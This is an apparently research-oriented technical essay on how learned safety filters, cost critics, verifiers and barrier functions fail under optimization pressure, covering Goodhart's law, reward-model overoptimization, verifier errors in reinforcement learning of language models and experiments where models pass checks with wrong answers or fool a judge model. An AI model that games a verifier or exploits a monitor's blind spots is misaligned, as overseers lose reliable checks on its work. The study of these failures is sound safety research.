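Shperberg and colleagues' table of catastrophic pairs is a list of patches in Armstrong's sense, and a neural network trained on the same pairs learns from those patches. Nobody can tell from the network's weights which catastrophic actions it has missed, whereas the table lists the actions it blocks.

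### A ranked list

Suppose a warehouse robot can reach its goal by crossing a pedestrian aisle or by driving around it. The safety filter's training data includes collisions at 3 m/s but none at slightly lower speeds.

| Option | Reward | Safe? | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the aisle at 3 m/s | 10 | No | Block |
| Cross the aisle at 2.9 m/s | 9.8 | No | Accept |
| Drive around the aisle | 7 | Yes | Accept |

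With the best option blocked, the optimizer compares rewards of 9.8 and 7 and crosses the aisle at 2.9 m/s. The safety column doesn't affect the choice because the designer left safety to the filter instead of including it in the reward. The chosen option resembles the blocked one because the robot's speed both earns the reward and creates the danger, not because the calculation favors similar options.

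The robot makes this choice more consistently under stronger optimization pressure. Suppose a policy chooses between the two accepted options with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/T}$, where a smaller $T$ means stronger pressure. It picks the unsafe option 57 percent of the time at $T = 10$, 94 percent at $T = 1$, and 99.6 percent at $T = 0.5$.

Blocking 2.9 m/s as well makes the robot go around the aisle only if the filter also blocks every other unsafe option with a reward above 7. Crossing at 2.8 m/s, for example, might have a reward of 9.6. A collision penalty would also work if it reduced the average reward of the unsafe option by more than 2.8 points. If one in ten crossings at 2.9 m/s ends in a collision, the penalty per collision must exceed 28 points, nearly three times the reward for the best option on the list.

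### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a safety filter, the goal is to execute only safe actions, and the measure is the filter's score. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains with examples. Three of the four have a clear counterpart among filter errors.

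Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between a measure and the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players by height will get a team that plays less well than its height suggests, because the tallest players tend to be those whose height overstates their ability. In a learned safety filter, the corresponding error is random noise in the score. If the filter overrates some unsafe actions and underrates others, the unsafe actions it accepts will tend to be ones it overrated. The effect is most direct when the filter itself chooses the action with the highest score, as Sue and colleagues' filter does when it replaces a rejected proposal. A Bayesian estimate would correct for this by pulling extreme scores back towards typical values, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that such estimates often require too much computation and are trustworthy only if the prior reflects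 the world well.

In causal Goodhart, someone tries to bring about an outcome by changing something that is correlated with it but does not cause it, like a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers happen to be long, a learned reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. A filter makes the same error when it relies on a feature that was correlated with safety in its training data but does not cause it. Suppose the careful driving policy kept to the middle of the lane and also drove slowly, and the filter learned to treat lane position as a sign of safety. It will then accept a policy that speeds down the middle of the lane. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected causal and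 regressional effects to look alike in their experiments, and counting a filter's false acceptances would not separate them either.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. This corresponds to a filter's errors in states far from its training data, such as the corner that the careful policy never took fast. Demski and Garrabrant find this kind especially scary because weak optimization may give no warning of it. One way to limit it is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction $f$ of a trusted distribution instead of choosing the single best option. If the average error under the trusted distribution is at most $c$, the quantilizer's expected error is at most $c/f$. For example, if a careful policy proposes a gap action in 0.01 percent of its decisions, a quantilizer that draws from the best 1 percent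 of those proposals picks a gap action at most 1 percent of the time. The bound gets worse as $f$ shrinks, and Demski and Garrabrant leave open where a trusted distribution would come from.

Adversarial Goodhart has no clear counterpart if the learner is unaware of the filter. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton reserve it for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. The braking policy in the previous section does neither, because it has no representation of the filter or of the wrong braking rate in the filter's formula. It brakes later only because doing so earned more reward. Its exploits fall under the other three kinds.

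Demski and Garrabrant argue more broadly that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some adversarial strategies, so strong optimization can select one even if nobody outside the system is hostile. A small network that turns sensor readings into motor torques can represent few such strategies, but an agent that can reason about its own monitoring can represent more. Unlike an adversary, an unaware learner has no reason to behave well until the tests are over, so its exploits should appear in any test that runs the trained policy under realistic conditions. Testing a filter against deliberate attacks still makes sense for an unaware learner, because the learner can arrive at the same wrongly accepted action as an attacker.

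According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Solving the early ones is therefore weak evidence that the later ones are solved.

### Thin and heavy tails

The harm from optimization depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it. They then keep only the candidates with the highest $M$. What happens to $G$ as this selection gets stricter depends on the tails of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values falls. Normal and exponential distributions have thin tails. In a power-law distribution, the probability falls much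 more slowly, so extreme values are far more common.

| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, but the measure becomes less informative |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off below its maximum |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure tracks the goal almost perfectly |
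| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | The measure and the goal become negatively correlated |

Power-law errors cause harm because the highest scores among the candidates that pass the bar tend to belong to the worse ones. When a power-law error exceeds some large value $x$, the average excess is proportional to $x$. A candidate with a low $G$ needs a larger error to pass, so it also tends to pass by more.

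How strict selection can be before trouble starts varies enormously with the distributions of the goal and the error. With normal distributions and an error one tenth as spread out as the goal, the measure remains useful until selection is stricter than about one in $10^{21}$. With power-law errors and a bounded goal, even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal is too low for selecting fewer than about the top 14 percent. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with two power laws, the harm appears only when selecting about one in four million, so a test with a few thousand candidates would not have revealed it.

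These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors. The error still averages zero at every level of the goal, but optimizing the measure makes the goal infinitely bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the outcome for normal distributions, as long as the goal varies more than the error. In their heavy-tailed example, optimization drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one might expect.

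Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that predicting where optimization turns harmful requires a mathematical description of the error, and they therefore argue for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI. Filters differ in how well their error can be described. In the braking example, anyone who measures the brakes can calculate the error exactly, but nobody can do this for a network with dozens of inputs.

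### Passing a threshold is a weaker form of optimization

These results describe selection for ever higher values of a measure, whereas a policy under a safety filter only has to reach the filter's threshold and gains nothing from a higher score. Let $G$ now be an action's true safety margin, negative if the action is unsafe, and let the filter accept the action if $M = G + \xi \ge 0$. An unsafe action passes only if the filter's error $\xi$ is at least $|G|$.

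But if more dangerous actions earn more reward, as in the braking example, the accepted action with the highest reward is the one with the largest shortfall that its error covers. Reward then selects for large errors even though the score stays near the threshold, so the tail of the error distribution matters again. The largest of 1,000 independent normal errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, and the largest of a million is about 4.9, so a margin based on 1,000 test actions would have to grow by about half to cover a million. With the power-law errors in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with a bounded goal, the margin would have to grow about sixteenfold.

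By contrast, a policy trained to minimize an estimated safety cost pushes the measure itself to an extreme, so the tail results apply to it much more directly. They also apply to fallbacks that choose the action with the highest safety score.

### Selection against a learned checker

Drawing $N$ candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one is a convenient way to vary optimization pressure, which increases with $N$. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used this method with short computer programs. Each of its 60 tasks had a hidden four-step program built from operations such as adding one or squaring, and a candidate's true quality was the share of eight test cases on which it gave the right output. The learned checker was a simple regression on a program's length and on which operations and pairs of operations appeared in it. It was fitted to 1,000 labeled examples per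 task and never ran the candidates.

A random candidate had an average quality of 0.079. When the researchers ran every candidate and kept the best, quality rose steadily to 0.831 at $N = 2048$. When they instead kept the candidate that the learned checker scored highest, that score kept rising with $N$, but true quality peaked near $N = 512$ and fell to 0.104 at $N = 2048$. The extra selection lost most of the earlier gain, though the result was still slightly better than a random pick.

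Reddy M and Karmakar then repeated the experiment with about ten billion possible programs, and the decline did not recur. Under a similarly simple checker, quality peaked at 0.191 and was 0.184 at $N = 4096$, a difference that could easily be chance. Under a stronger checker, quality was still rising at $N = 4096$, although it had reached only 59 percent of what selection by running the programs achieved. Quality can therefore collapse under selection pressure but does not always, and a better checker can postpone or perhaps avoid the collapse. The experiment is also more like a policy that minimizes estimated cost than one that has to pass a filter, since selection always favored the highest score.

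Another test bears on whether exploitation requires intent. The researchers asked a language model to write subtly wrong code that would fool another model acting as judge, but most of the code was correct. The judge underrated this code by 0.21 on average. The researchers then took 32 honest attempts at each problem and picked the one the judge overrated most, which gave an average error of 0.53 in the candidate's favor. None of that error came from an attempt to deceive. However, the selection used the true scores, which an optimizer does not have, so the result shows how much error was available to find, not how much a policy would have found.

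### Verifier errors in language-model training

Language models now learn much of their mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze what happens when the check, or verifier, sometimes accepts a wrong answer. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct answer, so its only errors are wrong answers that pass. The reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so a model can raise its average reward by giving more correct answers or more wrong ones that pass.

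Whether wrong answers take over depends on their share of accepted answers and on how much the answers have in common. Wrong answers that the filter accepts contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a larger share adds more to its own growth. An update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may also raise the probability of accepted errors, even more than that of correct answers, or it may hold them back. In a simple simulation, the outcome depended on the starting share. When 10 percent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose along with reward. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout.

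Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers had built the shortcut into the task and taught the model to use it beforehand, so these figures show how large the gap between accepted and correct answers can get, but not how often it occurs.

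Reddy M and Karmakar saw a similar decline without planting a shortcut. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs, using a learned reward model that they never updated. Over 400 steps the learned reward rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the true reward, measured by running the code, climbed to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. A model trained directly on the true reward also declined, from a peak of 0.69 to 0.46, so part of the fall may have had causes other than the learned reward. They report one run with each reward.

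Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, which contains the prompts, the answers and the verifier's decisions, cannot reveal these errors. It would look the same whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong. No method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. Audits supply the missing information by checking whether particular accepted answers are correct. In the digit task, a correction based on audits of a quarter of the accepted answers brought correctness to 95.2 percent.

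This limit applies less strictly to safety filters, because a robot's training record usually contains both the filter's decision to allow the action and the crash. It applies in full only where violations do not appear in the data, for instance because the simulator does not model them or the run ends before they happen.

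## Learned safety critics that underestimate cost

Researchers who compared learned safety critics with the true costs found that the critics' estimates were too low for much of training, even though the critics learn from a record that usually includes the robot's crashes. One likely cause is that training moves the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost, then uses the estimates for those same actions to update the critic in other states.

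### How a cost critic learns and how a policy uses it

At each step the environment charges a cost $c$, for example 1 for touching a hazard and 0 otherwise. A cost critic estimates the discounted sum of costs that follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its policy:

$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Most critics learn this by bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate with the help of another. After the agent takes $a$ in $s$, pays $c$, reaches $s'$ and chooses $a'$, the update is

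$$Q_C(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_C(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,c + \gamma\,Q_C(s',a')\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Repeated updates carry a cost back from the step where it occurs to the steps that led there. That is how a critic can learn to avoid Shperberg and colleagues' chain of states that ends in disaster. Errors travel back in the same way. If the critic puts the cost of $(s',a')$ at 10 when it is really 20, the target for $(s,a)$ is about 10 too low as well.

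A policy can also use these estimates without the threshold filter described earlier. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the policy maximizes estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost, and $\lambda$ rises while the cost exceeds a limit $d$ and falls while it is below. PID Lagrangian also adjusts $\lambda$ for the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is rising. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits each update to a trust region of policies close to the current one. Among the policies in that region whose predicted cost is within $d$, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

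The multiplier and the trust region limit the average cost, so an agent can occasionally touch a hazard and still satisfy the constraint. In papers on these methods, a constraint violation means an average cost above $d$, not a single entry into the failure set.

An error in a cost estimate can do more harm than an equal error in a reward estimate. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly. The cost estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a fixed limit. If the true cost is just above the limit and the estimate is just below it, the algorithm lowers the Lagrange multiplier when it should raise it.

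### Why the lowest estimate tends to be too low

Suppose the critic's estimate $\hat{Q}(a)$ of each action's cost is the true cost $Q(a)$ plus an error that averages zero. The lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for any particular action, so its average is at most $Q(a)$ for every $a$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat{Q}(a)\right] \le \min_a Q(a)$$

If two actions both have a true cost of 50, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, the lower estimate is 48 in three cases out of four and 52 in the fourth. It therefore averages 49, and with three such actions the lowest estimate averages 48.5, even though each action's estimate is right on average.

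The critic can underestimate cost even when its estimates improve the agent's choice of action. If the true costs are 50 and 51 instead, an agent that picks the action with the lower estimate incurs an average cost of 50.25, compared with 50.5 if it picked at random. But the critic's estimate for the chosen action averages 49.25, one point below the true average.

Bootstrapping makes this worse. Suppose each state has two equivalent actions, every estimate has a new error of the same size, and the target always uses the lower estimate. Each step back along the chain then lowers the estimate by about one more point. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true cost ten steps before the state whose true cost is 50 is 45.2, but the critic's estimate averages 35.8. If the critic were a table that averaged over many visits, the errors and the bias would shrink. A neural network has to fit many states with the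 same weights, so some error usually remains.

Many algorithms never take this minimum explicitly, because they train a policy network to choose the actions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that the same bias arises there. When the cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm adjusts the policy to lower the critic's estimate. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy after a small step of this kind, and $\pi$ the policy after an equal step that lowers the true cost. On average over states,

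$$\hat{Q}(\hat\pi) \le \hat{Q}(\pi) \le Q(\pi) \le Q(\hat\pi)$$

The outer inequalities hold because each policy does better on the quantity that its own step lowered. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate cost on average at $\pi$, which is true if its errors there average zero. Under this assumption, the critic underestimates the cost of $\hat\pi$, the policy that the agent will run.

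### Reward selects underestimates too

As in the earlier arithmetic on rare errors, an agent that seeks reward among the accepted actions tends to pick those whose cost the critic underestimates, even if nobody has used the critic to minimize cost.

Consider three actions and a filter that accepts an estimated cost of at most 51. The errors are again 2 up or down.

| Action | Reward | True cost | Possible estimates | Chance of passing |
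|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 49 | 47 or 51 | 100% |
| B | 2 | 52 | 50 or 54 | 50% |
| C | 3 | 52 | 50 or 54 | 50% |

An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost chooses B or C, which are over the limit, 37.5 percent of the time. Its true cost averages 50.1, within the limit. An agent that picks the accepted action with the highest reward chooses B or C 75 percent of the time, and its true cost averages 51.25, above the limit. In both cases, the critic underestimates the true cost of the chosen action by 1.5 points on average.

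The two effects need different corrections. A separate critic that played no part in the choice would estimate the cost of the chosen actions correctly on average, which removes the bias from the training targets. But this correction comes after the agent has acted, so preventing the unsafe action requires the filter itself to reject B and C. Requiring two independent critics to accept an action would reduce the reward-seeking agent's share of unsafe choices from 75 to 44 percent.

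Both effects operate during training, and their strengths vary with the multiplier. When the multiplier is high, the policy is optimized mostly for low estimated cost. When it is near zero, the policy is optimized for reward and drifts towards behavior whose cost the critic underestimates.

### What researchers measured

Gao and colleagues measured the error of the cost critics in CPO and PID Lagrangian during training. At intervals, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and subtracted the average discounted cost from the critic's estimate. Both methods' critics underestimated cost throughout training in various environments. Gao and colleagues describe the error as significant but show its size only in graphs.

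Their main experiments used two families of simulated tasks. In four navigation tasks, a simple point robot or a car drives to a goal past eight hazards, or circles inside a boundary. In four others, walking and running robots earn reward for speed but are subject to a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. PID Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit on at least two of the running tasks, and CPO exceeded it on one of the car tasks. Both earned more reward on those tasks than the corrected versions.

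The derivation above does not fully explain these results, because the methods Gao and colleagues tested learn from fresh data and estimate the cost of states, not actions. The pseudocode for their own method fits such a critic to runs of the current policy, with no minimum over actions. Another possible cause is that the critic lags behind a policy that changes at every update, but lag would make the estimates too low while the policy's cost is rising and too high while it is falling, and the measured estimates were consistently too low.

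Wu and colleagues measured the bias in a setting that fits the derivation better. They tested a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic. This algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it keeps learning from data that older versions of the policy collected, so the critic must estimate costs for actions that the data may not contain. On two example tasks, they compared the critic's estimates with the average cost over 100 episodes under the current policy. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy exceeded its cost limit. They too report the size of the bias only as curves. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also attributes the poor safety of off-policy Lagrangian methods to underestimated costs.

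Neither comparison measures false acceptances. A critic can underestimate cost on average and still assign every unsafe action a higher cost than every safe one. In that case, a stricter threshold would prevent false acceptances. A critic can also be accurate on average but wrong about the few actions with high reward. The difference between estimated and measured cost combines the effects of minimizing cost, seeking reward and the critic lagging behind the policy, without showing how much each contributes.

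### Upper confidence bounds from several critics

Wu and colleagues replace the single critic with an ensemble of $E$ critics that differ only in their initial weights and learn from the same data. The policy and the multiplier then use an upper confidence bound, which is the average estimate plus $k$ times the standard deviation across the critics:

$$\hat{Q}_C^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean}_i\,\hat{Q}_C^i + k\cdot\text{std}_i\,\hat{Q}_C^i$$

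If four critics estimate an action's cost at 8, 9, 11 and 12, their average is 10 and their standard deviation is about 1.6. The bound is 10.8 with $k = 0.5$ and 13.2 with $k = 2$. If all four critics estimate a second action's cost at 10.5, its bound is 10.5 for any $k$. The policy therefore favors the second action at both values of $k$, even though its average estimate is higher. The bound penalizes low estimates that only one or two critics produce.

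On the two example tasks, the bound with $k = 2$ was usually above the true cost. The final algorithm, CAL, used four to six critics and set $k$ to 0.5 on almost every task. Without the bound ($k = 0$), the policy exceeded the cost limit far more often, and on two of the navigation tasks it never learned to stay within it. Larger values of $k$ lowered the cost further but also reduced the reward, because the policy avoided actions that were safe but unfamiliar. Adding critics increased computation and helped mainly on the harder tasks.

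The bound depends on how much the critics disagree, so it can be too low when critics trained on the same data make the same error. In one of Wu and colleagues' navigation tasks, costs were so rare that the critics had little to learn from, and early in training the bound did not exceed the true cost. As training continues, the critics' estimates converge and the correction shrinks. Wu and colleagues count this as an advantage because the policy can move closer to the limit, but it is an advantage only if the estimates converge on the true cost.

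CAL also ran on an advertising platform, where a bidding policy could change only once a week and had to meet each advertiser's target return. In the third and fourth weeks, CAL missed 18.2 and 17.3 percent of the targets, while four other methods missed between 19.5 and 23.1 percent. CAL also brought in more than twice the payments of any of them. But it differs from those methods in more than the bound, so the improvement could have other causes.

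Ensembles can also be used to lower cost estimates rather than raise them. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explores with a lower confidence bound on cost, so the agent tries actions whose cost may be below the average estimate. This can collect the data that corrects a critic's mistakes, but it also leads the agent to actions whose cost the critic may be underestimating.

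### Critics trained to overestimate failure

An earlier approach makes the critic pessimistic from the start. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, using only a signal that is 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. They add a term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q_C] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q_C - \text{target})^2\right]$$

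Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term, not the learning rate. Minimizing the loss raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. These effects roughly cancel for actions the policy shares with the data, so the estimated risk rises mainly for new actions, where a critic is most likely to be wrong.

The critic then filters the agent's exploration. The algorithm draws up to 100 actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and executes the one with the lowest estimate. If none passes, it still executes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the rate in the previous round. If the agent has just failed more often than permitted, the threshold is negative. Risk is a probability, so an accurate estimate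 can never pass, and the algorithm executes whichever sampled action has the lowest estimate. The lowest of 100 estimates with independent normal errors is about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. The actual underestimate should be smaller, because errors for similar actions are correlated and the critic's deliberate overestimation partly offsets it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, in which a point robot and a car avoided traps, a robot arm pushed a block under two different safety rules, and a four-legged robot learned to walk without falling. It cut failures during training by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and a critic ensemble also came close to zero failures, but later in training. Because the method also uses a Lagrange multiplier and a trust region, the comparison does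 not isolate the effect of overestimating. Stricter limits slowed the growth of reward. Even with a permitted failure rate of zero, the agents failed quite a few times early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in a critic that had seen little data. Failures fell below the limit after about 500 episodes.

Researchers have since applied similar pessimism to learning from fixed data sets. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), for example, forces the critic's average estimate above a set value on unsafe actions and on actions outside the data. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2025) compares several such methods on simulated running robots. CPQ assigns high costs to unsafe and unfamiliar actions, BCQ-Lagrangian relies on a Lagrange multiplier, and the paper's own method, DRCORL, combines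 a pessimistic critic ensemble with a penalty for departing from the behavior in the data. In the table, the reward is scaled to the best and worst runs in the data, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Robot | BCQ-Lagrangian: reward (cost) | CPQ: reward (cost) | DRCORL: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 (8.40) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.88 (0.89) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.06 (63.94) | 0.71 (14.7) | 0.86 (0.00) |
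| Hopper | 0.81 (14.92) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.68 (0.79) |
| Walker2D | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.74 (0.30) |

CPQ stayed within the limit on three robots but earned almost no reward on one and less than the worst run in the data on another. On HalfCheetah, it exceeded the limit by a wide margin despite its pessimism. DRCORL did better on every robot, but Guo and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of any critic, so the table cannot show whether more accurate cost estimates were the reason.

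### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' method, called MICE, raises the estimated cost only near states where the agent has recently been in trouble. It stores the states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. For each new state it finds the ten nearest stored ones and computes an extra cost

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{l_i^2 + 0.001}}$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of them, measured in a compressed version of the state. Before scaling, a state identical to all ten gets an extra cost of about 3.2, a state at distance 0.1 from all of them gets 0.95, and at distance 1 the extra cost is only 0.1.

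The critic learns from the real cost plus $\beta$ times this extra cost. The algorithm raises $\beta$ when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured on recent runs, and lowers it when the estimate is above, to keep the critic from becoming too pessimistic. $\beta$ also decays to zero over training. Gao and colleagues' proof that the critic converges to the true cost relies on this decay, and it covers critics stored as finite tables, not neural networks.

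In their experiments, the critic's error came close to zero. The policy stayed within the limit throughout training on the running tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of the comparison methods on most tasks. On two navigation tasks, they also tried the simpler remedy of training two critics and using the higher estimate, which reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks' errors, which would also weaken the benefit in the three-action example.

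In another test, replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises the estimate for safe and dangerous states alike, so it doesn't show the policy which states are dangerous. The result also suggests that the critic's average error matters less than which states its errors occur in.

The method needs extra computation because it compares every training sample with the stored states. Like Shperberg and colleagues' table of catastrophic actions, the memory cannot protect against a hazard that no recent run has reached. The tests assumed noise-free cost signals, which Gao and colleagues note real sensors may not provide. For tasks such as driving, where unsafe experience is expensive, they suggest filling the memory from existing data.

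### Bias or a slow multiplier

Underestimation and broken limits occurred together in these experiments, but a policy can also exceed its limit with an accurate critic, for example because a Lagrange multiplier takes time to adjust. If the multiplier is 1, the cost stays 2 above the limit, and each update adds 0.01 times the excess, the multiplier needs 1,000 updates to reach 21. In the meantime, the policy may keep collecting reward at an unsafe cost. Once the cost is back under the limit, the multiplier takes time to fall, and the policy becomes needlessly cautious.

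CAL corrects this by adding a second penalty that responds immediately. It replaces the multiplier with $\lambda + h(\hat{Q}_C^{\text{UCB}} - d)$, or zero if that is negative, where $h$ is a constant that Wu and colleagues set to 10 on most tasks. In the example, the penalty weight jumps from 1 to 21. When they set $h$ to zero and kept the upper confidence bound, performance oscillated severely, which hurt both the reward and the policy's ability to stay within its limit. On two example tasks, the full algorithm exceeded the limit much less than the upper confidence bound alone did, even when the bound used a much larger $k$. So in these experiments, the multiplier's instability caused violations that a more pessimistic critic did not prevent.

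Removing the bound while keeping the faster penalty also led to many more violations, so the bias matters separately. The two causes also interact. If the true cost is 2 above the limit but the critic underestimates it by 3, the estimate is 1 below the limit, and the faster penalty drops to zero at once.

CPO recalculates its multipliers at each update, so lagging multipliers can't explain why it exceeded the limit on one of Gao and colleagues' car tasks. But its guarantee is loose even with a perfect critic. With Gao and colleagues' settings, the worst-case excess is 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage, the amount by which the new policy's actions can cost more than the old policy's in any one state. A uniform underestimate would also do no harm in CPO, because the algorithm can measure the current policy's cost from its latest runs and uses the critic only to predict how that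 cost will change. An error that is the same everywhere cancels out of that prediction. The critic misleads the update only if it makes dangerous actions look less costly, relative to safe ones, than they are.

A simulation experiment could separate these causes by running the same algorithm with the same seeds, but replacing the critic's estimates with costs measured by simulating the current policy many times from each state and action. If violations largely disappeared, the critic would be responsible. Otherwise, the multiplier or the size of the policy updates would be. Restoring the critic but evaluating its chosen actions with an independent critic would then show how much of the critic's effect came from minimizing noisy estimates and how much from maximizing reward. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues ran this experiment, probably because the simulations would take a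 lot of computation.

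## Learned barrier functions near the edge of the safe set

A barrier-function filter tightens only near the edge of the safe set, so a small error in a learned barrier function matters little in the middle. Maximizing reward often leads the policy to the edge, where the same error can change whether the filter accepts an action.

### The barrier condition and the correction

Suppose the system moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $f$ describes how it moves on its own and $g$ how the action $u$ changes that. With a barrier function $h$ and a positive constant $\alpha$, the filter passes an action if

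$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\left(f(x)+g(x)u\right) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

The left side is the rate of change of $h$. The inequality allows $h$ to fall quickly when it is large but prevents it from falling when it is zero, so a system that starts with $h \ge 0$ keeps $h \ge 0$.

If the proposed action $u_{\text{prop}}$ fails the condition, the filter solves a quadratic program, which finds the closest action that meets it:

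$$\min_{u \in U} \|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a(x)\cdot u \ge b(x)$$

Here $U$ contains the actions that the actuators can carry out, $a = g^\top\nabla h$, and $b = -\nabla h\cdot f - \alpha h$. If the actuators impose no limit, the answer is a formula, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use to filter thousands of simulated robots at once:

$$u = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{b-a\cdot u_{\text{prop}}}{\|a\|^2}\,a$$

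A robot that follows velocity commands is 0.5 m from a wall, with $h$ equal to the distance and $\alpha = 1$ per second, so $f = 0$, $a = (-1, 0)$ and $b = -0.5$. The policy's proposed velocity is 1 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it, which gives $a\cdot u_{\text{prop}} = -1$, below $-0.5$. The formula adds $0.5 \times (-1, 0)$, which slows the robot to 0.5 m/s towards the wall and leaves its speed along the wall unchanged. If the filter acts every 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 0.45 m and the next limit on its speed towards the wall is 0.45 m/s. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so the robot never reaches the wall.

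A filter that acts only at intervals generally loses a little of the guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the system stays within a bounded region, $h$ can then fall below zero by at most $\mu/(\alpha\,\Delta t)$, where $\Delta t$ is the interval and $\mu$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as a straight line over one step. The bound goes to zero as the interval shrinks, and for a flat wall it is zero at any interval.

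### Four errors

A learned filter can get each part of the condition wrong:

| Error | Effect near the edge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ is too high | The filter puts the edge past its true position | False acceptance |
| The gradient is too flat or points the wrong way | The filter underrates how fast an action approaches the edge | False acceptance |
| The dynamics omit a drift or overrate the brakes | Same as above | False acceptance |
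| The condition ignores actuator limits | It demands more than the actuators can deliver | Infeasible problem |

The opposite errors, such as a value that is too low, make the filter reject safe actions. If these errors are large enough, no action passes and the problem is infeasible too.

Suppose the network overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.3 m. When the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, the filter allows 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, which is harmless because this robot can still stop. At 2 cm, the filter allows 0.32 m/s, and the robot hits the wall within one step.

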